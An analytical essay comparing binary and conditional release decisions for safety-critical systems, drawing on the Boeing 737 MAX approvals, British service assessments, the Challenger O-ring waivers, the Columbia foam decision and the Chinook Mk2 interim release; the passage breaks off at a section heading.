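# Pass-or-fail and conditional release decisions for safety-critical software and AI models

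## What a release decision can say, and the case for each form

A release decision is a formal judgement on whether a system may go into use. Someone makes one before an airliner carries passengers on new control software, before a government website opens to the public, and before an AI company offers a new model to its customers. *System Engineering the Mission Critical Software Release Decision* (Woods, 2010) places the decision after testing and before delivery, and separates it from the analysis of whether the software is ready.

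A release decision can err by releasing a system that does not meet the requirement (a false clearance) or by holding back one that does (a false rejection). Woods writes that software released too early may be too buggy to do its job, while software released too late may find that its customers have left for a competitor. Stricter tests usually reduce false clearances but increase false rejections, especially where a system must pass many tests at once.

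Who decides varies by field. A regulator decides for aircraft, and a panel decides for British government websites. The panel normally has a lead assessor, a user researcher, a designer and a technical lead, who spend about four hours watching a demonstration and questioning the team, according to the official guide *What happens at a service assessment*. Carmakers work under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics that grades safety requirements from A to D. For grades C and D, every release for production needs a positive report from assessors independent of the development team, according to *Assessment of functional safety according to ISO 26262:2018*, a guide by the consultancy Kugler Maag.

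Assessors generally want written evidence. In its *Best Practice Guideline*, ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, warns that verbal statements are not enough and that a supplier needs evidence and an accepted safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. In *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No-Go Decision*, Weinstock, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) list release among the decisions that assurance cases support. Many teams decide less formally. The informal methods in Woods's survey include "Bunch Of Guys Sitting Around a Table" and letting the schedule decide.

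A release decision can take several forms. A binary gate has two outcomes, pass or fail. A conditional approval is permission to release with stated conditions. Some gates also have a middle verdict between pass and fail, such as "ready with caveats" or "manual review". The US drug regulator used to issue one, the "approvable" letter, but abolished it. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed even though the system does not meet a requirement or constraint. On its own, a waiver requires no further action, whereas a condition leaves somebody with a duty until closure. Closure is the recorded finding that someone has met the condition or that it no longer applies.

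### Three kinds of condition

Conditions differ mainly in when they apply. The European approval for the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service in 2021 included all three kinds.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within six months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the sensor malfunctioned, the program repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. In November 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2020), published its proposed terms for lifting the ban. It issued the binding version, *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021), on 27 January 2021.

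A precondition is a condition that someone must meet before use begins. Here, the airline had to install new flight control computer software, version P12.1.2 or later, before an aircraft's next flight.

An operating limit restricts who may use a released system, where, and how. EASA banned a class of high-precision landing approach (RNP AR) because the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor during such an approach affects the guidance that keeps the pilot on the intended path (EASA, 2021). For AI models, a common operating limit is the limited release, in which the developer makes a model available only to selected users.

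A post-release obligation is work that the developer must finish after the system is in use. For example, Boeing agreed with EASA to make the aircraft's systems more resilient to sensor failures, and to study the design of the cockpit alerts within twelve months.

These conditions differ greatly in what they require. An inspector has to verify a software version only once. The ban on an approach works only if every crew follows it on every flight for as long as it lasts. The sensor work depends on effort from a company that already has the approval it wanted. Most of the disagreement about conditional approval concerns operating limits and post-release obligations, because a precondition, if people respect it, keeps the system out of use until the work is done.

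### The case for a plain yes or no

Few of the people bound by an approval ever read it. Most hear from a colleague or a headline that the system is approved. People can pass on an unconditional approval accurately this way, but they often leave out the conditions of a conditional one.

In the British assessments, a service that gets "met" continues to the next phase of development, and one that gets "not met" needs more work and a reassessment. The official guide adds that "not met" does not mean the team failed, and Government Digital Service's *Not meeting the Service Standard doesn’t mean you failed* (2020) is entirely about that point. People evidently took even a binary verdict to mean that they had failed, but neither text suggests that anyone was confused about whether the service could go ahead.

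A pass-or-fail decision also avoids the need to track unfinished work after release, because the system isn't released until the work is done. With a conditional release, someone has to remember each open condition, pay for the work and check it, perhaps years later and after the people who agreed to the condition have moved on.

Withholding release also gives a regulator leverage, because a developer will work hardest on whatever stands in the way of release. American Machinist's *Boeing 737 MAX Faces a New Software Issue* describes a case from September 2026. Boeing had found a fault in the aircraft's navigation software that could make automated vertical guidance fail after a crew abandoned a landing. Bryan Bedford, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that the agency had not concluded whether the fault endangered flights, and that it would delay the newest model,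 the MAX 10, until it was satisfied. Boeing had well over a thousand orders for an aircraft it could not deliver, which gave it a strong motive to settle the question. The regulator has less leverage after delivery. Grounding a fleet hurts airlines and passengers as well as the manufacturer, so the regulator will hesitate to do it over late paperwork or a slow upgrade.

### The case for conditions

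Defenders of conditional approval argue that evidence comes in degrees, but a pass-or-fail decision gives the same "fail" to a system that narrowly misses one requirement and a system that is hopeless, even though the assessors know the difference. Delay also harms people, including some who would have been better off with the imperfect system than with none. And some evidence comes only from use. Even after twenty months of review, EASA committed to monitoring the 737 MAX closely in service to catch problems early.

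Two British departments have acted on similar reasoning. *From daunting to demystified* (Agnew and Sellars, 2025) describes how the Department for Business and Trade replaced the ratings "met", "not met" and "met with conditions" with green, amber and red. Amber means that the service misses a non-critical part of the standard, and the team may continue while fixing it. Agnew and Sellars write that under the old system, teams feared failing in front of senior people, booked their assessments late and scrambled to prepare slides that ticked every box. A drawback of high-stakes gates is that developers prepare for the assessment and neglect the product. Even so, Digital by Default's *We need to talk about…Service Assessments* (2015), written by a practitioner, credited the assessments with raising standards and called them "a necessary evil".

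Compliance with the standard at the Department for Business and Trade rose from 50% to 76% in the year after September 2024. The rise can't all be credited to the colour ratings, because the department also began working with teams earlier, trained more assessors and encouraged them to be more supportive, which may have led them to give higher ratings. Still, the figures are evidence against the fear that a middle rating must lead teams to stop trying.

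In the version that the Department for Education (DfE) adopted, amber replaces "met with conditions" and also part of what used to be "not met", according to DfE's *Get an assessment report*. Some services that would once have stopped now continue. DfE guards against abuse with a veto, described in its *Assess a service*, under which one red point makes the whole result red, however good the other thirteen are, and a red service must pause. Government is still moving away from using assessments as gates. In July 2026 the Government Digital Service announced plans to replace what it calls a static, assessment-led model with a "living system" that covers a service's whole life, according to Civil Service World's *GDS to reinvent Service Standard* (2026).

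Supporters of pass-or-fail decisions reply that even if evidence comes in degrees, the resulting action is all or nothing. An aircraft either flies on a given morning or stays on the ground. An approver who trusts most of a system can approve that part outright, reject the rest, and describe the degrees of confidence in the report behind the verdict. On delay, supporters argue that a conditional approver counts the benefit of going early as certain but only hopes that someone will meet the condition.

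Defenders of conditions answer the argument about leverage by saying that a pass-or-fail requirement tends to be dropped when enforcing it is too costly, and that the outcome may then be worse than under a planned condition. US law had barred the FAA from certifying the last two MAX models without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing resisted this requirement, arguing that all variants should share the same cockpit, and warned that it might scrap the two programmes. Congress gave in to this commercial pressure at the end of 2022. It lifted the bar and in return imposed a post-release obligation to make two safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet, as AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* recounts.

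They can also point out that a clean pass may hide unfinished work that a conditional approval would have listed. In early October, for example, an FAA review board decided that the navigation fault of 2026 was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit displays stay clear. According to Mint's *Boeing 737 Max 10 certification gets boost*, Boeing would send airlines a bulletin on how crews should respond, the FAA would issue its own, and engineers would continue working on a software update. United Airlines said it was not accepting new aircraft with the fault. On 20 October the FAA certified the MAX 10. The certificate confirms that the aircraft complies with all applicable design and safety requirements, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). That may well be right, but the certificate doesn't include the crew instructions or the promised update,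 so someone who read only the certificate would not learn of them.

### A worked example

The two sides disagree about whether the limits on a conditional release will hold, and a small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cause 100 units of harm in full use. Releasing it to everyone then causes 20 units of harm on average. Holding it back until engineers have found and fixed any flaw causes a loss of 10 units, all from delay. Releasing it to a tenth of the users cuts the expected harm from the flaw to 2 units, and delay for the remaining users adds 6, for a total of 8. If people ignore the limit, the expected harm is 20 units, the same as in a full release.

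| Choice | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hold | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Limited release, limit kept | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Limited release, limit ignored | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If people keep to the limit with probability *p*, the limited release has an expected loss of 8*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 − 12*p*. This is less than 10 only if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

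Compared with holding, the limited release saves 2 units if the limit works and loses 10 if it doesn't, so the limit must work five times out of six to break even. The limited release is better than full release at any *p* above zero. An approver who asks only whether conditions are better than no conditions will therefore always accept them, even when waiting would be better.

The threshold for *p* rises with the chance of a flaw. If that chance is 30% instead of 20%, the expected loss is 30 for full release and 9 for a limited release whose limit is obeyed, so *p* must exceed 20/21, about 95%. At 40%, the expected loss from limited release is 10 even if the limit is always obeyed, so it never beats holding back the release. This is a problem for conditional approval in practice, because people are most tempted to add conditions when they doubt a system, and that is when an unreliable limit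 does the most harm.

The evidence gained from use favors a limited release. Suppose lessons from the first tenth of users avoid another 3 units of loss later, provided the limit holds. The loss from a limited release is then 5 units when people keep to the limit, and the threshold falls to two in three. It is hard to estimate in advance how much the developer will learn from a trial or how well its limits will hold, but the approver can raise *p* by writing conditions that others can check.

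### What makes a condition checkable

A checkable condition has a test that shows whether someone has met it, an owner who must meet it, a deadline, and a consequence for missing the deadline. The software condition in EASA's directive has all four. The test is that a part number must show as installed on both flight control computers. If it does not, the airline, as the owner, must correct the fault before the next flight, which is the deadline. The consequence is that European law forbids anyone to operate an aircraft except in accordance with the directives that apply to it.

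Boeing's promise about the sensors was much weaker at first. EASA's announcement of November 2020 made Boeing responsible for a general aim, further resilience to sensor failures, but set no date or penalty for this part of the work. Congress added both two years later. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the resulting rules. The aircraft must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed alerts. One year after the MAX 10's certification, no new MAX may receive its airworthiness certificate without them, and three years after certification, no MAX may fly without them. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, and the FAA has committed to monitoring both Boeing and the airlines.

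Even this had a weakness, because Congress counted the deadline from an event with no set date, and the event took place nearly four years later. The certification on 20 October 2026 fixed the dates at October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for the existing fleet, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The final deadline falls almost nine years after the promise. Choi (2026), writing for Boeing in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, said that the system had passed its certification tests and that a retrofit would follow.

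Amber ratings fall somewhere in between. Under DfE's *Manage actions from an assessment report*, a team usually has up to three months to address them, records its progress in a live document that the assessors can see, and sends them evidence. The consequences of missing the date are less clear. The team may agree with the assessors to mitigate the problem or put it on the roadmap for a later version, so a determined team could probably leave an amber point unresolved for a long time. The *Get approval to spend Beta amber evidence review* (2024) describes a case where amber points were resolved, for a website that departments use to ask permission to spend money. Assessors reviewed six points of the standard again, rated all six green, and cleared the service to move towards a public trial version. The team must pass a further assessment before it switches off the old system.

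### When a condition is legitimate at all

Even a fully checkable condition can stand in for a judgement that nobody has made. The clearest rule against this comes from medical research. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a research ethics committee, must approve most federally funded studies on people. Federal rules require the board to find first, among other things, that the study minimises risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits. *Guidance on IRB Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010), from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), explains when a board may attach conditions to its approval. The guidance is non-binding, but OHRP's parent department, HHS, states that it still reflects the office's general thinking.

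Under OHRP's test, a board may approve with conditions if it can already make every finding that approval requires, assuming that the investigator will meet the conditions. If even one finding has to wait for the investigator's answer, the board must defer or refuse.

For example, a board may worry that a study could cause bleeding in people who have recently taken aspirin. If it asks the investigator to clarify whether the study excludes such people, it does not yet know the risks and cannot approve the study. If it instead requires the investigator to add aspirin use in the past 14 days to the list of exclusions, it knows what it is approving and can approve the study on that condition. A member of the office staff can then check that the exclusion has been added.

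OHRP also does not allow a new study to begin research on people until a designated person with suitable expertise has accepted the investigator's changes. The approval takes effect on the date of that acceptance. In software terms, each condition on the approval is a precondition for release. The board must record the conditions and the date they were met, and give both to the investigator.

A board may also approve part of a study, but only if that part would be scientifically valid and meet every criterion without the rest. OHRP gives the example of a study of people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, for which the investigator has supplied too little information about the children and the pregnant women. The board can approve the study for adults who are not pregnant. The guidance is looser for studies already under way. If a new risk comes to light, the board can give the investigator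 30 days to revise the consent form and let current participants continue, while barring new ones until someone has verified the revision.

The European approval of the 737 MAX largely fits this pattern. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported EASA's head as saying that the agency had every confidence in the aircraft's safety and would not have approved it otherwise, and that Boeing's later work would raise an already sufficient level of safety. On that account, the safety finding did not depend on the promised sensor upgrade. EASA withheld permission for RNP AR approaches, where the compliance work was incomplete, much as a board would leave out the pregnant women. A sceptic might ask why US law will forbid anyone to fly the aircraft without the upgrade after October 2029 if it was safe enough without it in 2021. Perhaps standards rose. But an approver under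 pressure could claim of almost any product that it is safe enough now and that the missing work can be required later, so OHRP's test only works if the people who apply it are honest about which findings they have made.

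## The Space Shuttle launch constraint that was waived six times

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. In July 1985, after the worst damage so far, NASA's booster project manager put a formal block on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

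### How NASA cleared a Shuttle to fly

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes four levels of flight readiness review, numbered from the top down. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates and sent their own to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle programme at Level II. Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. A management team met again the day before launch to close out any open work.

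Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project, at Level III, from the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah from steel segments. A primary rubber O-ring sealed each joint between segments, with a secondary O-ring behind it as a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

A launch constraint was a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Under a 1980 Marshall memo, any open problem with a part whose failure could cause the loss of the crew, the vehicle or the mission counted as a constraint. It stopped being one if engineers had acted to prevent a recurrence, or if they had sufficient reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the next flight. On paper, a constraint was a precondition for launch, with an owner, a deadline and a consequence, but lifting it depended on whether somebody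 found the reasons sufficient.

### Six waivers

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the bottom of a booster that had flown in April on flight 51-B. Gas had eroded the primary ring by 0.171 inches, and the ring had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held but lost 0.032 inches. In February, engineers had projected that erosion in nozzle joints would not exceed 0.070 inches on the primary ring and 0.004 inches on the secondary. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission that the damage to the secondary ring was something "that we certainly did not understand". He imposed a launch constraint, which Marshall's problem-tracking system recorded on 10 July.

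Mulloy waived the constraint for the next flight, 51-F, at the end of July, and for each of the five flights after that, the last in January 1986. At a hearing, the commission's chairman, William Rogers, told him "you put it on and you take it off", and Mulloy agreed. Before each waiver, Mulloy consulted Lawrence Wear, the rocket motor manager, who reported to him and gave him the reasons for going ahead.

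Those reasons were based on tests and calculations. Before a flight, technicians checked each joint for leaks by pressurizing the space between its two rings. The putty that shielded the rings from the motor's heat could hide a leak in the primary ring at 100 pounds per square inch, the pressure used for 51-B. Marshall concluded that 51-B had flown with a primary ring that could never have sealed, and that testing at 200 pounds per square inch would reveal any similar defect. A new calculation put the worst erosion of the secondary ring at 0.075 inches if a primary ring failed anyway, and in tests rings had still sealed after losing 0.125 inches.

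The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the O-rings through them. The Rogers Commission found that as NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds, the share of flights with O-ring trouble in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Mulloy objected that the putty and other things had changed over the same period, so the rise in pressure alone proved nothing. His point about the statistics is fair, but a manager who can't explain why damage is becoming more common has little basis for concluding that it won't happen next time. On at least four of the six flights, gas again eroded an O-ring or got past one.

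The people who dealt with the constraint disagreed about what it meant. Mulloy said they had to "address" the latest damage at the readiness review. When Rogers asked whether that meant thinking about it, Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the damage was within past experience and whether the earlier reasons for flying still held. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood a constraint to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. But he had not realised there was one on this problem, although a Thiokol letter cited the number of the record that listed it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, considered a constraint "a big deal" and asked how many NASA had waived for flight 61-C, but Wear couldn't tell her.

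Mulloy had treated a similar problem much more strictly in 1983. After severe erosion of a nozzle on flight STS-8, he refused to let the next Shuttle fly with the nozzles it already had, though some people thought it could. NASA rolled the vehicle back from the launch pad, replaced a booster segment, and launched about two months late. Mulloy may have been less strict in 1985 because there was no better part to swap in. That August, Thiokol was still sending NASA lists of possible designs, 43 for the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joints.

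### A closure without a signature

In a December 1985 telephone conference, Marshall asked Thiokol to close out problems that had been open for a long time. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems. On 10 December his superior, Allan McDonald, sent Wear a letter requesting the closure, in which he also noted that a full solution was still some time away. When Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

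Wear gave a different account of what Marshall had wanted. On 24 December he had written to Thiokol to complain that it had 20 open problems and had closed only one in six months. He told the commission he had wanted Thiokol to solve its problems faster. He and Mulloy said they had rejected the request to close this one because the formal tracking was a useful double check. However, Wear never answered McDonald's letter. The staff who ran the tracking system logged the request on 18 December and marked the problem as closed on 23 January, without the project office's signature.

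At earlier readiness reviews, a quality representative had told the managers which constraints were open. Nobody did so before Challenger's flight, 51-L, because the system showed no open constraints. Mulloy testified that he still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it for Challenger as well, but there is no record of this seventh waiver.

Also on 23 January, Moore issued a directive that conditionally approved Challenger to fly, "pending closeout of open work", a satisfactory countdown and the completion of the remaining action items. On paper, NASA kept to these conditions. Participants at the 25 January meeting reported that they had closed every action from the readiness review, but none of those actions concerned the O-rings. Neither Thiokol's certificate of 9 January nor the endorsement that Mulloy co-signed on 15 January mentioned the O-rings, and the Rogers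 Commission found no mention of them in "several inches of paper" from the whole chain of reviews.

Mulloy first insisted that he had told "everyone" about the problem. When Ride pressed him, he conceded that he had never explicitly told the higher reviews that there was a constraint and that he had waived it. The commission found that Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint, the reason for it, or the waivers. The finding about the reason seems too strong, because Moore recalled hearing at a July 1985 review that both rings had eroded on the April flight and that the higher test pressure would deal with the problem. He knew about the damage, but not that anyone had classed it as grounds for not launching.

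### Concealment or routine

The Rogers Commission saw the problem mainly as a failure to pass information upward. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that no system required every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. Its best evidence came from the night before the launch, when Thiokol's engineers, worried about the cold, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Neither Aldrich nor Moore heard about the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

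The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to find managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. She told Davies (1996), in an interview about her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that the supposed violations turned out to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". She thought the commission had misunderstood the waivers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work, explains that the commission mistook a formal procedure for a reckless setting aside of requirements. The word "waiver" was certainly more ordinary inside NASA than outside it, because any part without a fail-safe design needed a waiver to fly.

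Vaughan called the pattern she found the "normalization of deviance". Each time the engineers found damage, they analysed it, decided it was tolerable and flew again. After the Shuttle came back, they judged the next case partly against that damage. Mulloy's testimony fits this pattern. He agreed that when erosion had exceeded the predicted maximum, he had waived the constraint on the ground that some margin was left. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, had compared this way of making decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison because the engineers' analyses had convinced them that flying was safe.

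Her account is convincing about the waivers themselves. Mulloy had the authority to grant them, the project office initialled each one, and somebody presented a technical case every time. It is less convincing about two other rules. NASA's procedures required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, and Marshall did not, according to the Rogers Commission. Marshall also appears to have ignored its own 1980 memo. An erosion problem in the field joints, which connected the segments, had been open since February 1984. By then NASA had classed these joints as parts whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and one of them later failed on Challenger. Under the memo, the erosion problem should have been a constraint too, but its record listed "none" under "launch constraints".

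In Marshall's defence, the reporting rules were confusing. In 1983 NASA had cut back the problem reports that went to Level II, and the commission found little agreement about which document applied to which problem. This confusion may explain some of Marshall's silence.

The commission's reading also has a weakness, because the information that did reach top officials changed very little. Besides what Moore heard in July, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing in August 1985 on every known case of O-ring erosion. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, but it included the recommendation that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The words "launch constraint" might have alarmed officials whom the erosion figures had not, since they would have shown that the problem was classed in Marshall's own system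 as a reason to stop. But an official who trusted Marshall's analysis could also have accepted the waivers.

Vaughan also explains how information can be lost without anyone hiding it. Each level leaves out detail when it summarises for the next, which she called "structural secrecy". In February 1985, for example, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage to a review at Marshall, including a warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached Level I, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

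### The foam that could wait

NASA did something similar 17 years later, this time by choosing a weaker condition from the start. On 7 October 2002, a piece of insulating foam about 12 inches long broke off the external fuel tank of the Shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required a named part of NASA to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch.

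The programme's managers assigned an "action" instead, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The fuel tank project had until 5 December to find the cause and propose a fix, although the next Shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped past the planned launch and return of the following flight, Columbia's. In effect, the managers had turned a condition for launch into a task that could be finished afterwards. The board suspected that the schedule influenced them, because a delay past early December would have kept a crew on the International Space Station beyond its 180-day limit and held up the station's construction.

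The change of label also affected what people discussed. NASA's rules required the next readiness review to address an open anomaly but not an open action, and the review documents for Columbia's flight did not mention the foam. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Foam from the same part of the tank struck its wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven aboard.

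### What a binary rule would have changed

If NASA had not allowed waivers, no Shuttle could have flown while a constraint was open. Mulloy would have had to close the problem before 51-F could launch in July 1985, or else ground the fleet, and Aldrich and Moore would certainly have known about a grounding. The confusion of December and January would also have mattered more, because mistakenly closing the problem would have cleared the Shuttle to fly instead of just removing an item from an agenda.

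Most likely, though, Mulloy would have closed the problem. The 1980 memo let him do so if he had sufficient reason to think it would not recur, and he believed the stronger leak test gave him that reason. David Acheson, a member of the commission, suggested to him that formal closure would have made no difference, because NASA would have kept flying with the new test either way. Closure would also have removed the problem from the flight-by-flight reviews. The waivers at least made somebody look at the O-rings again before each launch, until the false closure ended those reviews.

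NASA also went ahead with two flights after foam losses, under a rule that was binary in form. It classed the first known loss from that part of the tank, in 1983, as an anomaly, and closed it before the next flight because the damaged Shuttle had been repaired. There is no record of why the foam came off. After another loss in 1992, one office closed its anomaly two days before the next launch by declaring the damage an "accepted flight risk".

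If only a physical fix could have closed the constraint, Challenger would have stayed on the ground, even though the constraint concerned a different joint from the one that failed. The delay would have been long. In August 1985 a Thiokol supervisor wrote that some of the long-term solutions would take several years, and after the accident NASA needed almost three years to redesign the field joint and fly again. Mulloy had been willing to impose a two-month delay in 1983, but nothing in his testimony suggests that he or anyone above him would have accepted a delay of years for a seal that had not yet failed completely.

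## The interim release of the RAF's Chinook Mk2 and its engine software

In 1993 Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) had to decide whether the Royal Air Force could start using a rebuilt transport helicopter, the Chinook Mk2. The ministry's own testers could not verify its engine-control software. The ministry approved the helicopter with limits on how crews could fly it, one of which lasted nearly five years. On 2 June 1994, less than seven months after the first approval, a Mk2 hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland for reasons nobody has established, killing all 29 people on board.

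Much of what is publicly known about the approval comes from *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011). Lord Philip, a former Scottish judge, and three senior politicians examined whether the two pilots deserved the blame they had received. They could not compel witnesses.

### Two approvals

Two officials had to approve a military aircraft before a squadron could fly it. Testers at the Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment at Boscombe Down flew the aircraft and reported to a project team, which wrote the safety case. The Controller Aircraft, an official in the ministry's procurement arm, then issued a Controller Aircraft Release, which formally stated what the aircraft could do and within what limits. The RAF's Assistant Chief of the Air Staff gave the second approval, the Release to Service, which repeated the first and added any restrictions the RAF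 wanted.

Conditions were normal in this system. The ministry aimed for the fullest release possible, but when time or resources ran short, the Controller could issue an "initial" release with extra restrictions and lift them as the trials progressed.

The Mk2, formally the HC-2, was meant to fix the problems of the Mk1, which had entered service from December 1980. In August 1992 an internal RAF review had found unreliable systems, inadequate manuals and poor control over which aircraft carried which modifications. Boeing rebuilt the surviving helicopters to a common standard. The rebuilt helicopters had a Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC) system, which managed the engines by computer and made the aircraft easier to fly.

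### What Boscombe Down could not verify

When the project team drafted the Mk2's release in 1993, Boscombe Down could not support it. Its testers had no tools to read the FADEC software, so they could not verify it. The system also behaved too unpredictably for them to measure the risk, which they called "unquantifiable".

During testing and early service, engines shut down or surged without being commanded to, and a surge could overheat an engine enough to destroy it. Warning lights came on for faults that did not exist. Crews sometimes struggled to tell which engine was faulty, and treating the wrong one could be catastrophic. Most of these malfunctions happened on the ground.

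Boscombe Down recommended ways to reduce the engine risk, along with limits for other parts of the aircraft.

| Subject | Limit or instruction |
|---|---|
| Pre-flight checks | Test the system that stops an engine from running too fast |
| Fault displays | Follow set limits, on the ground and in flight, when the engine control unit shows a fault |
| Engine faults in flight | Land as soon as possible if either engine switches to its backup mode or behaves in an unexplained way |
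| "Engine Fail" warning | Treat it as possibly false, and expect it to go out after 12 seconds |
| Weight | Stay within 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that the aircraft can still land on one engine |
| Icing | Keep out of cloud or fog colder than +4°C until the icing trials are complete |
| Other systems | Take care in relying on the navigation equipment or flying without the automatic flight control system |

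Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release on 9 November 1993 despite the testers' refusal to support it. The release made their recommendations for reducing the risk compulsory. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, issued an almost identical Release to Service shortly afterwards.

Crews could easily check the load and temperature limits, but they had to judge for themselves whether an engine's behaviour was unexplained. Philip and colleagues found that some of Boscombe Down's emergency procedures were flawed or created further problems, and that the crews' reference cards needed frequent correction. As a result, crews could not respond to some engine emergencies by instinct.

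The weight limit did the most to make up for the missing knowledge, because a lighter aircraft could land on one engine whatever had stopped the other. But both engines relied on FADEC, and the limit did not protect against a software fault that stopped both.

The interim release would probably have failed OHRP's test for research ethics boards, because Boscombe Down could not judge the risk even if crews kept to every limit. Waiting was also dangerous, because each Mk1 sent to Boeing left the RAF with one fewer helicopter, and attacks on road transport had forced the army in Northern Ireland to move most of its troops by air. The ministry may have been right that flying the Mk2 was the smaller risk. But comparing the two risks required some estimate of both, and the ministry's testers could not estimate the risk from the engine software.

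### What "interim" meant

Philip and colleagues treat the interim release as a valid approval that allowed squadrons to fly the Mk2 within the release's limits. But the Chinook Justice Campaign, which families of the dead formed in 2024, says on its evidence page that "interim" means "not to be relied upon in any way whatsoever". If that is right, no squadron had permission to carry passengers in the aircraft.

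People disagree about what the interim status allowed, but nobody disputes that the release was still interim when the helicopter crashed. The campaign cites a 2012 MoD admission of this, and Philip and colleagues date the full release to September 1998.

The contents of the release count against the campaign's reading. Spiers set rules for when a crew should land, how long an engine warning could stay lit and the lowest temperature at which the aircraft could enter cloud. These rules would have been pointless if no squadron was supposed to fly the aircraft. The ministry's practice of granting restricted releases and widening them later also fits the official reading better.

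The campaign has a stronger argument that does not depend on the word. It lists internal memos, including one that refuses to recommend release because the software was unverified, one that recommends grounding the fleet, and one, written after the crash, that calls reliance on the software "positively dangerous". *Chinook ZD576*, a list of questions named after the crashed aircraft, asks who accepted the helicopter and its software without certificates of design and performance, and whether the ministry agreed to a "Limited Acceptance" and on what conditions. If the campaign describes the memos correctly, senior officials went ahead against specialists' advice. That would be a serious criticism of the decision to release, but it would not show that the release had no force.

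A clearer document might have prevented the argument over the word "interim". It can describe a full permission that will soon be replaced or a draft that nobody should act on yet, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing how the ministry used it.

### Flying on while the testers stopped

Boscombe Down stopped flying the Mk2 at about the time of the crash, but the squadrons kept flying it. Philip and colleagues explain that the testers had paused several times while the manufacturers resolved technical questions, and that this was not unusual. Test pilots take an aircraft towards the edges of what it can do, whereas squadrons fly within limits already approved, so a pause in testing did not affect the existing approval. Boscombe Down resumed flying in October 1994, after accepting the manufacturers' answers, and asked for no new limits.

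This reasoning works well when the doubt is about the limits of a helicopter's operating range. Doubt about how a helicopter handles at 24 tonnes is no reason to ground one that weighs 16. The reasoning works less well for software that might shut down an engine at any weight and in any weather. Philip and colleagues describe this second kind of doubt elsewhere in their report, writing that Boscombe Down stopped because it did not understand what had caused the malfunctions.

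Other evidence suggests that Boscombe Down's warning went beyond a routine pause. According to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*, a 2026 High Court judgment records a message from Boscombe Down on the day of the crash "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown". This could refer to the testers' own flights or to every Mk2 in the RAF. The campaign reads it as covering every Mk2 and says that Boscombe Down had grounded the aircraft.

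Even on the wider meaning, Boscombe Down could only advise. It did not issue either release, so its decision to stop flying did not withdraw one. Philip and colleagues do not mention any term of the interim release that would have suspended the squadrons' permission, or forced the Controller Aircraft to reconsider it, once the testers lost confidence. An approval that rests on continuing trials arguably needs such a term, because the approver has admitted that the evidence is incomplete and that the trials are meant to complete it.

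### Who knew about the limits

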